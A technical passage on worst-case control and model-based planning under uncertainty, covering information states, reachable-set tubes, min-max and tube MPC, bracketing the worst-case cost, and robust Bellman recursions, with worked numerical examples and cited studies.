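The recursion assumes that the planner knows the current state. If it receives only partial or noisy observations, the best action can depend on all its past observations and actions. With two possible observations and two actions per step, there are about 2.1 million possible histories by step 10, and the recursion would have to compute a value for each.

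Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems*, replace the history with a summary called an information state. The summary must contain enough to determine the worst cost at the end and which summaries are possible at the next step. A recursion over these summaries gives exactly the same value as one over full histories. This value is the largest cost that can occur, not the largest expected cost.

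For a cost incurred at the end, the set of states still possible given the observations is always an information state. Suppose the machine's owner sees only a vibration gauge. It can read low if the machine is good or worn, and high if it is worn or broken. After a low reading, the machine must be good or worn. After it runs for a step, all three conditions are possible, and a high reading then narrows them to worn or broken. Three conditions have only seven non-empty subsets, so the owner never needs more than seven summaries, however long the history. If costs add up over the run, the owner must also track the total cost so far that goes with each possible condition, so the number of summaries can grow.

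Other systems have simpler summaries. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023), a later and more general treatment, covers systems whose observations arrive $n$ steps late. For these, the last observed state and the $n$ actions since then are a sufficient summary.

With many states, the number of subsets is itself too large, and the planner has to merge similar ones. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error that this causes in the final cost, $\delta_t$ the largest error in the set of possible next summaries, and $L_{t+1}$ a bound on how quickly the approximate cost-to-go changes from one summary to another. The errors add up backwards:

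$$\alpha_T = \epsilon_T, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{t+1} + L_{t+1}\,\delta_t.$$

The resulting policy's worst-case cost is at most $2\alpha_0$ higher than that of the best policy with full memory. Every step adds a term to $\alpha_0$, so the guarantee weakens as the horizon grows.

In the 2022 experiments, an agent had six steps to get close to a moving target on a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles, and it saw the target's position only to within one cell. Over five starting positions, the exact recursion took 80 to 2,111 seconds, while an approximate recursion that merged nearby cells took 27 to 330 seconds. For one starting position, the approximate recursion returned a worst-case distance of 5, although no policy can guarantee less than 6. The approximate value is therefore not a valid bound by itself, but adding $\alpha_0$ makes it one, because it differs from the true worst-case cost of the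 resulting policy by at most $\alpha_0$.

An unknown but constant model also fits this scheme if it is treated as a part of the state that the planner never observes directly. For the pole, the hidden part is the coefficient $a$, and the information state includes the interval of values still consistent with the observed motion. In the example with a good action, a bad action and two possible models, the worst-case cost over ten visits is 1, incurred on the visit that reveals the model.

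## Finite horizon, continuous states: bounding cost with tubes

The backward recursion stores a cost-to-go for every state, which is impossible when the state is continuous, such as a position, an angle or a speed. For such systems, planners usually work forward. At each step they compute a set that contains every state the system could have reached, and they bound the cost of that step by the highest cost of any state in the set. The sequence of sets is called a tube. The resulting bound is rarely exact, and how loose it is depends on the shape of the sets and on whether the plan uses feedback from the system.

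### From reachable sets to a cost bound

The first set contains only the starting state, $X_0 = \{x_0\}$. Each later set must satisfy

$$X_{t+1} \supseteq \left\{ f(x, \pi_t(x)) : x \in X_t,\ f \in \mathcal{P} \right\},$$

and if bounded disturbances act on the system, it must cover all of those too. The cost over $H$ steps is then at most

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \max_{x \in X_t} c(x, \pi_t(x)).$$

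The proof is by induction. The real state starts in $X_0$, and whenever it is in $X_t$, the next state is in $X_{t+1}$, because the true dynamics are in $\mathcal{P}$. Each step allows any model in $\mathcal{P}$, so the bound also holds against an adversary that can change the model over time.

For the pole, the policy $u = -0.6x$ halves the tilt at every step under the nominal coefficient of 1.1. The next state is $(a - 0.6)x$ with $a$ between 1.0 and 1.2, so the tilt shrinks to between 40% and 60% of its previous value. The tube is $X_t = [0.4^t, 0.6^t]$, and the cost bound over 20 steps is the sum of $0.36^t$, or 1.56. This bound is exact, because the system incurs that cost if $a = 1.2$.

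### Where the slack comes from

That example is unusually favorable because one value of $a$ is the worst at every step. Suppose instead that the planner waits for one step and then applies a push of $-1.44$, which cancels the tilt exactly if $a = 1.2$. Over three steps the states are $1$, $a$ and $a^2 - 1.44$. The tube consists of the point 1, the interval from 1.0 to 1.2 and the interval from $-0.44$ to 0, so the bound is $1 + 1.44 + 0.19 = 2.63$.

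The true worst case for a constant $a$ is 2.44, at $a = 1.2$. If $a$ could change between steps, the worst case would be 2.50, with $a = 1.2$ at the first step and $a = 1.0$ at the second. So about 0.06 of the slack comes from letting $a$ change when both steps actually share one unknown coefficient. The other 0.14 comes from taking the maximum separately at each step. A tilt of 1.2 at step 1 and a tilt of $-0.44$ at step 2 are both possible, but not in the same run.

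A common way to handle an uncertain linear model forgets even more. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes how planners rewrite the system as

$$x_{t+1} = \hat A x_t + \hat B u_t + \tilde w_t, \qquad \tilde w_t = \Delta_A x_t + \Delta_B u_t + w_t,$$

where $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the model's errors, and then treat $\tilde w_t$ as an ordinary disturbance. For the pole, $\tilde w_t = (a - 1.1)x_t$, which is at most 0.1 in size while the tilt is at most 1. If the planner keeps that limit for the whole run, the tube narrows only towards a half-width of 0.2, because the planner allows for a disturbance of 0.1 even when the pole is almost upright. With the same feedback as before, the bound over 20 steps rises from 1.56 to 2.29, and over 100 steps it reaches 5.49, although the true worst case is still 1.56. Recomputing the limit from the current set, as $0.1\max|x|$,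 removes the slack entirely.

Computing the ranges of $ax$ and $-0.6x$ separately and then adding them can do far more damage, because it ignores the fact that both terms contain the same $x$. The second set becomes $[0.04, 0.48]$ instead of $[0.16, 0.36]$. From then on the interval widens by a factor of 1.8 per step, and after 20 steps it runs from about $-8{,}700$ to 8,700, even though the pole is upright. Writing the next state as $(a-0.6)x$ before computing the range avoids the problem here, but in larger systems it's often impossible to remove every repeated variable by rearranging.

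### The shape of the sets

The exact reachable set usually has a complicated shape, so the planner encloses it in a simpler one. When the planner does this at every step, the errors compound. For example, if the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step and the first set is a square, the true set only rotates, but the smallest upright box around a rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times too wide, and a quadratic cost computed from it is about a million times too high.

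An ellipsoid avoids this error because a linear map turns it into another ellipsoid. Ellipsoids handle disturbances less well, because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, and the planner must enclose the sum in a new one at each step.

A zonotope is the set of points $c + \sum_i \xi_i g_i$, where $c$ is the centre, the $g_i$ are fixed vectors called generators, and each $\xi_i$ ranges from $-1$ to 1. Known linear dynamics transform the centre and the generators, and a box of disturbances adds a few more generators, so the new set is computed without slack. The number of generators grows with every step, and the planner eventually has to merge some of them, which introduces slack. If the dynamics matrix is uncertain, the planner also has to enclose the new set in a zonotope instead of computing it exactly.

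The table compares these sets for a system with six state components, assuming that the zonotope has gained six generators at each of 20 steps.

| Set | Numbers to store | Main source of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Interval box | 12 | Rotation and mixing between components |
| Ellipsoid | 27 | Adding disturbances |
| Zonotope | 726 | Uncertain matrices, merged generators |
| Lipschitz ball | 7 | Equal growth in every direction |

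A Lipschitz ball takes the least computation. Its radius follows the growth formula for one-step errors, so it can grow rapidly even when the real system contracts in most directions. A tube built from a Gaussian process can use any of these shapes, but the allowed error depends on the location, so the planner needs the largest error over the whole current set. A wide set tends to include regions with little data, which makes the next set even wider. Many planners instead propagate a mean and a covariance through a linearised model. This is fast, but the resulting ellipse is not guaranteed to contain the true state with any stated probability.

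The last step, finding the highest stage cost in each set, can also be difficult. With a quadratic cost, it is easy for an ellipsoid, and for a box if the cost has no cross terms between components, but it is NP-hard for a general zonotope. Planners therefore use an upper bound on the maximum for zonotopes. A local search can't provide this bound because it may stop at a point where the cost is below the maximum.

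### Why the plan must react

The pole's policy does well because each push depends on the tilt at that moment. A planner could instead simulate the nominal model, write down the pushes $-0.6, -0.3, -0.15, \dots$ and apply them whatever happens. If $a$ is exactly 1.1, the two plans are identical. If $a = 1.2$, the tilt under the fixed pushes is

$$x_t = \tfrac17 \cdot 1.2^t + \tfrac67 \cdot 0.5^t,$$

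which is near 5.5 after 20 steps. Under feedback it is $0.6^{20}$, or less than 0.0001. The costs over those 20 steps are 69.7 and 1.56, although the nominal model predicts 1.33 for both.

No valid tube around the first plan can be narrow, because the set of states the plan can reach really is wide. Every small error grows by 20% per step, and nothing in the plan corrects it. Knuth and colleagues similarly note that when planners use Gaussian processes, their uncertainty ellipses grow without limit over long horizons unless a feedback controller is already known.

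Their own planner makes feedback part of the plan. Suppose the real state is within $\epsilon$ of the planned state $x_k$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the learned model's one-step error. The controller looks for an action that, according to the model, leads from the real state to the planned $x_{k+1}$. The model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, so the real system ends up within $\epsilon$ of $x_{k+1}$. The error therefore doesn't accumulate, and the tube's radius stays at $\epsilon$. Before adding a step to the plan, the planner checks that such an action exists, within the actuators' limits, for every state within $\epsilon$ of $x_k$. This requires at least as many control inputs as state components, and a learned model in which the action enters linearly.

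In simulation, Knuth and colleagues measured the largest distance between the planned and the actual path in each run:

| System | Runs | Guaranteed radius | Worst run, with feedback | Average, with feedback | Average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 0.099 | 12.84 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Robot arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

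With 97.5% confidence in each of the three estimated Lipschitz constants, the radii hold with about 93% confidence. In tests with obstacles, the quadrotor followed 500 plans without a collision, and the arm came within 4% of its guaranteed error in the worst of 20 plans.

Feedback helps only where the model is accurate enough to produce the right correction. When a standard planner ignored the limits of the training data, the quadrotor's average error was 4.3 without feedback and 10.6 with it.

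The method bounds tracking error, and therefore how far the run can violate constraints such as obstacle avoidance, but it does not bound cost. A cost bound is easy to add if the stage cost depends only on the state and changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. If the tracking error is at most $\epsilon$, the run's cost exceeds the plan's by at most $K\epsilon(H-1)$. This bound grows linearly with the horizon, whereas the tracking error without feedback can grow exponentially.

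### Min-max planning over actions and over policies

The gain of 0.6 was given in advance. A min-max planner instead searches for the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, and the result depends on which kinds of plan are allowed. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, distinguish open-loop min-max MPC, which chooses one sequence of actions, from feedback min-max MPC, which chooses a sequence of rules that each give the action as a function of the state at that step. They judge that the open-loop version is generally too conservative and often severely underestimates what the system can safely do.

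In the pole example, the difference is large. Against a time-varying adversary, the best fixed sequence of pushes is $-1.1$ followed by zeros. Its worst-case cost over 20 steps is 24.2, because any tilt left after the first step can keep growing. The rule $u = -1.1x$ guarantees a cost of at most 1.01.

An MPC controller replans at every step, so it is never stuck with the old sequence. On the pole, open-loop min-max MPC would apply $u = -1.1x$ each time and incur a cost of at most 1.01, while predicting that the cost could reach 24.2. The more serious harm comes from constraints. If the tilt must stay below 2, no sequence of 20 pushes satisfies that limit for every possible $a$, so the controller would declare an easy problem unsolvable. (Lin, Hu and colleagues, in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, study how a replanning controller actually performs, but they bound its regret,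 and only for sufficiently small errors in the dynamics.)

The search over rules is harder because a rule is a function, with infinitely many values to choose. Kerrigan and Maciejowski assume a known linear system, bounded disturbances and a convex cost. The planner then only needs to consider sequences of disturbances from the corners of the disturbance set. Any disturbance between the corners is a weighted average of them, so the planner can average the corresponding actions with the same weights. Linear dynamics average the states with those weights too, and since the cost is convex, the cost of the average can't exceed the highest cost among the cases averaged.

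The planner assigns a separate sequence of actions to each sequence of corners. A causality constraint requires two action sequences to be the same for as long as their disturbances have been the same, because otherwise the plan would rely on knowing future disturbances. With a suitable cost built from absolute values, the problem is a single linear program. The program can be very large, though, because even a single disturbance with two extremes produces about a million sequences over 20 steps.

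### Affine feedback and tube controllers

A cheaper approach restricts the rules to a simple family. The natural choice is linear feedback $u_t = K x_t$ with a gain $K$ to be optimised, but the state after two steps then contains $K^2$, after three steps $K^3$, and the problem is not convex. The remedy is to let the action depend on past disturbances:

$$u_t = v_t + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} M_{t,j}\, w_j.$$

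The state after two steps is then

$$x_2 = A^2 x_0 + AB v_0 + B v_1 + (A + B M_{1,0})\, w_0 + w_1,$$

in which no two unknowns multiply each other. The same is true at every later step, so a convex cost stays convex. *Relationships between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints* shows that nothing is lost by the change of variables. Every affine rule that uses the current and past states has an equivalent rule of this form, and vice versa. The family therefore includes fixed sequences of actions, where all $M_{t,j}$ are zero, as well as corrections around a given stabilising controller.

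In *A convex parameterization for solving constrained min-max problems with a quadratic cost*, Kerrigan and Alamo apply the idea to worst-case quadratic costs and obtain a convex problem whose size grows polynomially. The number of variables is quadratic in the horizon (Goulart, Kerrigan and Ralph, *Efficient Robust Optimization for Robust Control with Constraints*). With one input, one disturbance and 20 steps, there are 210 variables, compared with the million sequences above. Hadjiyiannis, Goulart and Kuhn (2010) use affine rules to minimise expected cost under robust constraints, which is useful when the planner needs a guarantee only on the constraints. Buerger, Cannon and Kouvaritakis instead use dynamic programming to solve the min-max problem for linear systems with limited inputs. Their method is iterative, and the work per iteration grows only linearly with the horizon.

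An affine rule may not be optimal, since the best rule in Kerrigan and Maciejowski's problem consists of several affine pieces. But any rule's worst-case cost is an upper bound on the lowest achievable worst-case cost, so considering only affine rules can only make the bound looser.

With learned dynamics, the controller can compute the combined disturbance $\tilde w_t$ after each step as the difference between the observed and predicted states, but the disturbance's possible size depends on the state and action, and therefore on the plan. A fixed limit on $\tilde w_t$ restores convexity but introduces the slack described earlier.

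Tube MPC restricts the plan more severely. The designer fixes a gain $K$ in advance, and the planner optimises only a nominal path $z_t$ with nominal inputs $v_t$. The controller applies

$$u_t = v_t + K(x_t - z_t).$$

For the pole with $K = -0.6$, the deviation from the nominal path halves at each step and then receives a disturbance of at most 0.1, so it never exceeds 0.2. A tube with a constant half-width of 0.2 after the first step gives a cost bound of 2.49 over 20 steps. A homothetic tube keeps the shape of its sets but lets their size vary. If the planner recomputes the size from the current state, the half-width is $0.6^t - 0.5^t$, and the bound equals the exact worst-case cost, 1.56.

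Two papers combine such tubes with learning during the run. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) proves that each step's data are informative in every direction with at least a certain probability. Such a proof is needed to show how fast an estimate improves while the controller performs its task. In *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026), the controller updates its model and its gain, but goes back to the old ones if the new ones fail a check. This keeps the planning problem solvable at every later step, so the constraints keep holding. The guarantee on cost is indirect, in that the planned cost at the next step is at most a fixed fraction of the current one, plus terms for the disturbances and for changes in the model.

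*Adaptive Data-Driven Min-Max MPC for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Xie, Berberich and Allgöwer, 2026) bounds both cost and constraint violation without a tube. The dynamics are linear and may change over time, but the designer must know a set that always contains them and a limit on how fast they change. At each step, a convex program finds a linear feedback gain and an upper bound on the worst-case cost over an infinite horizon. If stage costs are non-negative, this bound also holds for every finite horizon.

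An old observation is still useful if a margin is added for how far the dynamics may have drifted since. In the three-state example, the dynamics can move by about 0.115 per step and are never more than 0.22 from the nominal ones, so most observations soon become useless. But the system repeats every 12 steps, so an observation exactly 12 steps old is nearly as good as a new one.

### Lower bounds and how to bracket the worst case

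A tube can be loose, and constructing it doesn't show by how much. The planner can gauge the looseness by also computing a lower bound on the worst-case cost. A fixed policy's cost under any model in the uncertainty set is a lower bound on that policy's worst-case cost, because the worst case is taken over all models in the set.

The two kinds of bound are easy to confuse because people often call the worst of many simulated models "the worst case". Suppose a planner draws 59 models at random and the highest cost among them is 10. If more than 5% of models have a cost above 10, the chance that all 59 draws missed them was below 5%. This result describes only the distribution the planner drew from. It does not limit how high the cost can be in the other 5% of models, and the true model may be one of them. With many unknown parameters, random draws rarely come near the worst combination. If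 a cost is high only when 20 independent parameters all lie in the top tenth of their ranges, about one draw in $10^{20}$ will find it.

A directed search does better. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of a bad model as a control problem of its own. Every model in the confidence band has the form

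$$f(z) = \mu(z) + b\,\eta(z)\,\sigma(z), \qquad -1 \le \eta(z) \le 1,$$

so an adversary who picks $\eta$ is in effect steering the system with an additional input, which is weak where data are plentiful. They call this input "hallucinated". If the adversary maximises the cost exactly and the band contains the true dynamics, the result is an upper bound on the policy's expected cost. In practice they represent $\eta$ by a neural network and train it by gradient steps, which may stop short of the maximum. What the algorithm then computes is the cost of a bad model that it has found, and hence, apart from errors in estimating that cost, a lower bound on the worst case.

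The method's theoretical guarantee is that, as learning continues, the average gap between the learned policies' worst-case performance and the best achievable worst-case performance goes to zero. This assumes that the dynamics, policies and rewards are smooth, that the confidence band holds at all times, and that the optimisation problems are solved exactly. The method bounds cost but does not handle constraints. On a simulated pendulum, a baseline that did not explore never learned to swing up. An earlier version of the method without an adversary did learn, but the robust version outperformed it as the perturbations grew stronger.

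When the upper and lower bounds are close, both are near the true worst case. In Knuth and colleagues' two-dimensional system, the worst observed error was 0.199 and the guaranteed bound was 0.215, so the bound could be only slightly tighter. For the quadrotor, the figures were about 0.01 and 0.134, and we can't tell from the tests whether the bound is loose or the bad cases are rare.

If the gap is too wide, the planner can split the uncertainty set and compute a tube for each piece. In the example with a delayed push, the model with $a = 1.2$ gives a lower bound of 2.44, and the tube over the whole interval gives 2.63. Splitting the interval at 1.1 gives 2.40 for the lower half and 2.49 for the upper half. The lower half can't contain the worst case, since 2.40 is below 2.44, so the planner discards it and splits the other half again:

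| Interval for $a$ | Upper bound | Gap to the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.634 | 0.194 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 2.493 | 0.053 |
| 1.15 to 1.2 | 2.454 | 0.014 |
| 1.175 to 1.2 | 2.444 | 0.004 |

Splitting also restores the lost dependence between steps, because the coefficient can hardly change within a piece. The refined bound therefore approaches the worst case for a fixed $a$ and no longer covers an adversary who can move $a$ between pieces. The method suits problems with few unknowns, since halving the range of each of ten parameters produces 1,024 pieces.

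The lowest worst-case cost over all policies, $W_H^*$, needs a different lower bound. The cost of one policy under one model is not enough, because another policy might do better. The planner needs the cost of the best policy for that model, which no policy can beat if the model is true. For the pole, this lower bound is 1, the unavoidable first cost. The rule $u = -1.1x$ guarantees a cost of at most 1.01, so no other policy can improve on that guarantee by more than 0.01.

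### Bracketing while learning safely

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a bracket to decide when a system has learned enough. The controller learns nonlinear dynamics with a Gaussian process during a single run, with no resets, and must never violate its constraints. It considers only policies that satisfy the constraints and return to a known safe set under every model in the confidence band.

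To bound the cost, they take the cost that the mean model $\mu$ predicts and add a penalty for uncertainty along the predicted path. The Lipschitz recursion leads to such a penalty if we replace the uniform error by the local width $w$ of the band:

$$J_H(\pi, f) \le J_H(\pi, \mu) + K \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} L^{t-1-i}\, w(\hat x_i, \hat u_i).$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy, $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the stage cost, and the states $\hat x_i$ and actions $\hat u_i$ follow the mean model.

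The lower end of the bracket is the lowest cost that any policy could achieve under the most favourable model in the band. The controller explores until the two ends are close. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it satisfies the constraints at all times, stops after a finite number of updates, and returns a policy whose cost over $H$ steps exceeds the best policy's by at most a multiple of a chosen tolerance.

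The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The noise must be bounded, the designer must know a limit on the norm of the dynamics, and the controller must start in a safe set where it already knows the dynamics well and can reach any state it chooses. If $L$ exceeds 1, the guarantee worsens exponentially with the horizon. Prajapat and colleagues compare this with an earlier analysis by Kakade and colleagues, whose bound grows only polynomially with the horizon. The earlier analysis has less of an advantage than this comparison suggests, because for linear systems with quadratic costs it requires a stabilising policy. With such a policy, $L$ is below 1 in a suitably weighted norm, so the newer bound is polynomial too.

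They also prove that no algorithm can work with much less data, though for very smooth dynamics this holds only up to logarithmic factors, which can be large. With six state components and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithmic factors in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of almost a million.

In the experiments, a simulated drone followed a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances, and a simulated car followed a race track. Over ten random seeds each, the method's total deviation from a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two baselines, one that never learned and one that explored first and optimised afterwards. Computing one sequence of controls for the car took 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor with a graphics card. The method reaches that speed by restricting the policies to affine ones and building the reachable set from a finite number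 of functions sampled from the Gaussian process. Sampled trajectories alone would give only an inner approximation of the reachable set, so the safety guarantee depends on a separate result by the same authors, which shows that a set built from such samples can contain all the reachable states.

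## Infinite horizon with discounting: what carries over

If no step can cost more than $c_{\max}$, the finite-horizon theory carries over almost unchanged to infinite runs with discounting, because the distant future contributes little to the total. In the control system, the stage cost $x^2$ grows with the tilt and has no upper limit, so the discounted worst case can be misleading or infinite.

### One equation for all steps

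Over a fixed horizon, the robust recursion gives a different cost-to-go for each step because the number of steps left keeps changing. Without an end, every step has the same future ahead of it, so a single function $V$ should satisfy $V = \mathcal{T}V$, where

$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s) = \min_u\left[c(s,u) + \gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,u}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\right].$$

This $\mathcal{T}$ is the robust Bellman operator. It takes a guess at the cost-to-go and returns a new one.

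Suppose two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ at every state. Their averages under any distribution $p$ then differ by at most $d$ too, and so do the maxima of those averages over $p$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces the difference to $\gamma d$. Adding the same stage cost to both and minimising over $u$ can't increase it, so

$$|(\mathcal{T}V)(s) - (\mathcal{T}W)(s)| \le \gamma d \quad\text{for every } s.$$

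An operator with this property is a contraction. If $V$ and $W$ both solve the equation, the distance $d$ between them satisfies $d \le \gamma d$, so $d = 0$ and there is only one solution, $V^*$. Applying the operator repeatedly converges to $V^*$ from any starting guess, and each application multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

The starting guess determines whether stopping early gives a valid upper bound. Starting from $V = 0$, $k$ applications give the worst-case cost of the first $k$ steps, which is lower than the infinite-horizon cost. Starting from $V = c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the guesses decrease toward $V^*$ without dropping below it, so the planner can stop at any time with a valid bound. For the machine that breaks with probability at most 0.02, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the worst-case cost is 66.4. After 100 applications, the guess is 31.5 when starting from zero and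 68.1 when starting from $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

The planner can also obtain $V$ another way, such as from a neural network, and then check that $V \ge \mathcal{T}V$ at every state. Raising $V$ never lowers $\mathcal{T}V$, so applying $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly to a $V$ that passes this check can only bring it down towards $V^*$, which makes $V$ an upper bound on $V^*$.

The policy that takes a minimising action in $V^* = \mathcal{T}V^*$ is stationary. Grand-Clément proves for a single known model that no policy does better, even with full memory, and we can adapt his argument to (s,a)-rectangular sets. Under any model in the set, the stage cost of this policy plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V^*$ of the next state is at most $V^*(s)$. Applying this bound at every step shows that the policy's total discounted cost is at most $V^*(s)$, even if the model changes during the run. For the lower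 bound, suppose an adversary fixes, for every state-action pair, the distribution that maximises the expected $V^*$ of the next state. Under that model, the stage cost plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V^*$ of the next state is at least $V^*(s)$ for every action, so every policy has a total discounted cost of at least $V^*(s)$. The optimal worst-case cost is therefore the same whether the adversary fixes the model or changes it over time. For s-rectangular sets, the stationary policy may have to randomise, as it does over a finite horizon.

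### Cutting off the tail

Let $W_T$ be the worst-case discounted cost of a policy's first $T$ steps and $W_\infty$ that of the whole run. Everything from step $T$ onward costs at most $\gamma^T c_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, so

$$W_T \le W_\infty \le W_T + \frac{\gamma^T c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Dave and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the largest cost that can occur. If every step costs at least $c_{\min}$, the lower bound rises by $\gamma^T c_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, and the gap between the bounds is proportional to $c_{\max} - c_{\min}$. When every step costs between 9 and 10, the gap is a tenth of what it would be if $c_{\min}$ were taken as zero.

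The ignored tail is at most 1% of the largest possible cost once $\gamma^T \le 0.01$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the largest possible cost is 100, and reducing the error to 1 takes 459 steps. Reaching the same 1% takes 44 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 4,603 with $\gamma = 0.999$. Tightening the accuracy has a smaller effect, since each further tenfold reduction in error adds only about half the number of steps needed to reach 1%.

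If the stage cost has a known upper bound, any method that bounds the cost of $T$ steps, including tube-based methods, also bounds the discounted cost over an infinite horizon.

### Looking ahead and estimating the rest

Planning 459 steps ahead before every action is rarely practical. Many MPC planners instead look $H$ steps ahead in the learned model, add an estimate $\hat V$ of the cost-to-go after that, and minimise

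$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,u_t) + \gamma^H\hat V(s_H).$$

Let $\epsilon_v$ be the largest error of $\hat V$ compared with the optimal cost-to-go. With an exact model, *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) bounds the loss of this planner against the best policy by

$$\frac{2\gamma^H\epsilon_v}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplies the error of $\hat V$ by 198 for $H = 1$, by 19 for $H = 10$ and by 1.2 for $H = 100$. A planner without a terminal value in effect sets $\hat V = 0$, so its $\epsilon_v$ is the largest optimal cost-to-go.

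A longer lookahead also relies on the learned model for more steps. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, include both errors. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the largest probability that the model misplaces in one step (half the L1 distance), and suppose that $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$. In terms of costs, and if the planner solves each $H$-step problem exactly, the loss is at most

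$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\epsilon_m\left(c_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\gamma^t + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\right) + \gamma^H\epsilon_v\right].$$

The factors $t$ and $H$ arise as in the simulation lemma, because the misplaced probability can grow by $\epsilon_m$ per step. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 20$, $\epsilon_m = 0.001$ and $\epsilon_v = 1$:

| Steps ahead $H$ | From model error | From value error | Bound on the loss |
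|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 198.0 | 202.0 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 18.9 | 23.6 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| 55 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 11.7 |
| 200 | 14.8 | 0.3 | 15.2 |

The best horizon is about 55 steps, although anything between 40 and 70 is nearly as good. If the value error rises to 5, the best horizon grows to about 137. If instead the model error is ten times larger, the best horizon falls to 16 and the bound rises to 63.

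The trade-off in this formula depends on $V_{\max}$. If we know nothing about the terminal value and set $V_{\max} = c_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 100$, the model-error term is $2\gamma\epsilon_m c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ for every $H$, or 19.8 in the example. The bound then keeps falling as $H$ grows, so no finite horizon is best. A short lookahead reduces the model-error term only if a wrong prediction of the last state changes $\hat V$ by much less than the largest possible cost.

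Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar bound directly for costs, in which the model-error term grows without limit as $H$ increases. Part of that growth comes from a looser estimate. They count $H$ steps' worth of model error at every step of the plan, while Sikchi and colleagues count only $t$ steps' worth at step $t$.

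Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that a designer rarely knows either error and so can't compute the best $H$. Their planner averages the estimates from all horizons up to $H$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per extra step. The average relies mostly on the model when $\lambda$ is near 1 and on the learned value function when $\lambda$ is near 0, so they lower $\lambda$ as the value function improves. In simulated tasks where the planner's model was deliberately wrong, such as a cart and pole with incorrect masses, they report performance comparable to planning with the true dynamics.

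Planners in the TD-MPC family use the same structure, and *TD-M(PC)²* restates Sikchi and colleagues' bound for them. With five steps of lookahead and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the value error by 39, so it gives no useful guarantee when the value function overestimates as badly as it did on the humanoid tasks. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on TD-MPC2 that measures uncertainty separately in the rewards, the dynamics and the terminal value. The planner adds these uncertainties to the predicted return to encourage exploration. In terms of costs, it subtracts them, so its score can be far below the actual cost.

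To bound the cost itself, the planner can combine worst-case planning over the $H$ steps with a terminal value that satisfies $\bar V \ge \mathcal{T}\bar V$. The worst-case cost of any known stationary policy has this property. The value computed at the start, $\mathcal{T}^H\bar V$, is then an upper bound on the worst-case cost of replanning forever. This bound never exceeds $\bar V$, and a longer lookahead never raises it. Because the uncertainty set already accounts for model error, the only drawback of a longer horizon is more computing time.

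### When a smaller discount factor plans better

The discount factor limits how far ahead a planner effectively looks, even without a fixed $H$. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found that when a model is learned from little data, choosing a policy with a discount factor $\gamma_p$ smaller than the true $\gamma$ can lower the true cost, which is still discounted by $\gamma$.

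The proposed explanation is overfitting: the more policies a planner can choose, the more likely one of them is to look good by accident. Let $\Pi_{\gamma_p}$ be the set of policies that are optimal under $\gamma_p$ for at least one set of transition probabilities, with the stage costs held fixed. At $\gamma_p = 0$ only the immediate cost matters, so without ties the set contains a single policy. The set never loses members as $\gamma_p$ grows. If a policy is optimal under some dynamics, it is also optimal under a larger discount factor once we add a suitable probability of staying in the current state at each step. This change scales the costs of all policies by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. For $\gamma_p$ close to 1 and $A$ actions in each of $S$ states, the set has at least $A^{S-2}$ members unless every state has the same lowest stage cost. With 10 states and 2 actions,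 that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

With $n$ observations of each state-action pair, known stage costs and probability at least $1-\beta$, the loss from planning with $\gamma_p$ is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma_p}\right)c_{\max} + \frac{2c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_p)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_{\gamma_p}|}{\beta}}.$$

The first term is the error from ignoring later costs, and it is zero when $\gamma_p = \gamma$. The second comes from the estimated model, and it grows with $\gamma_p but shrinks with more data.

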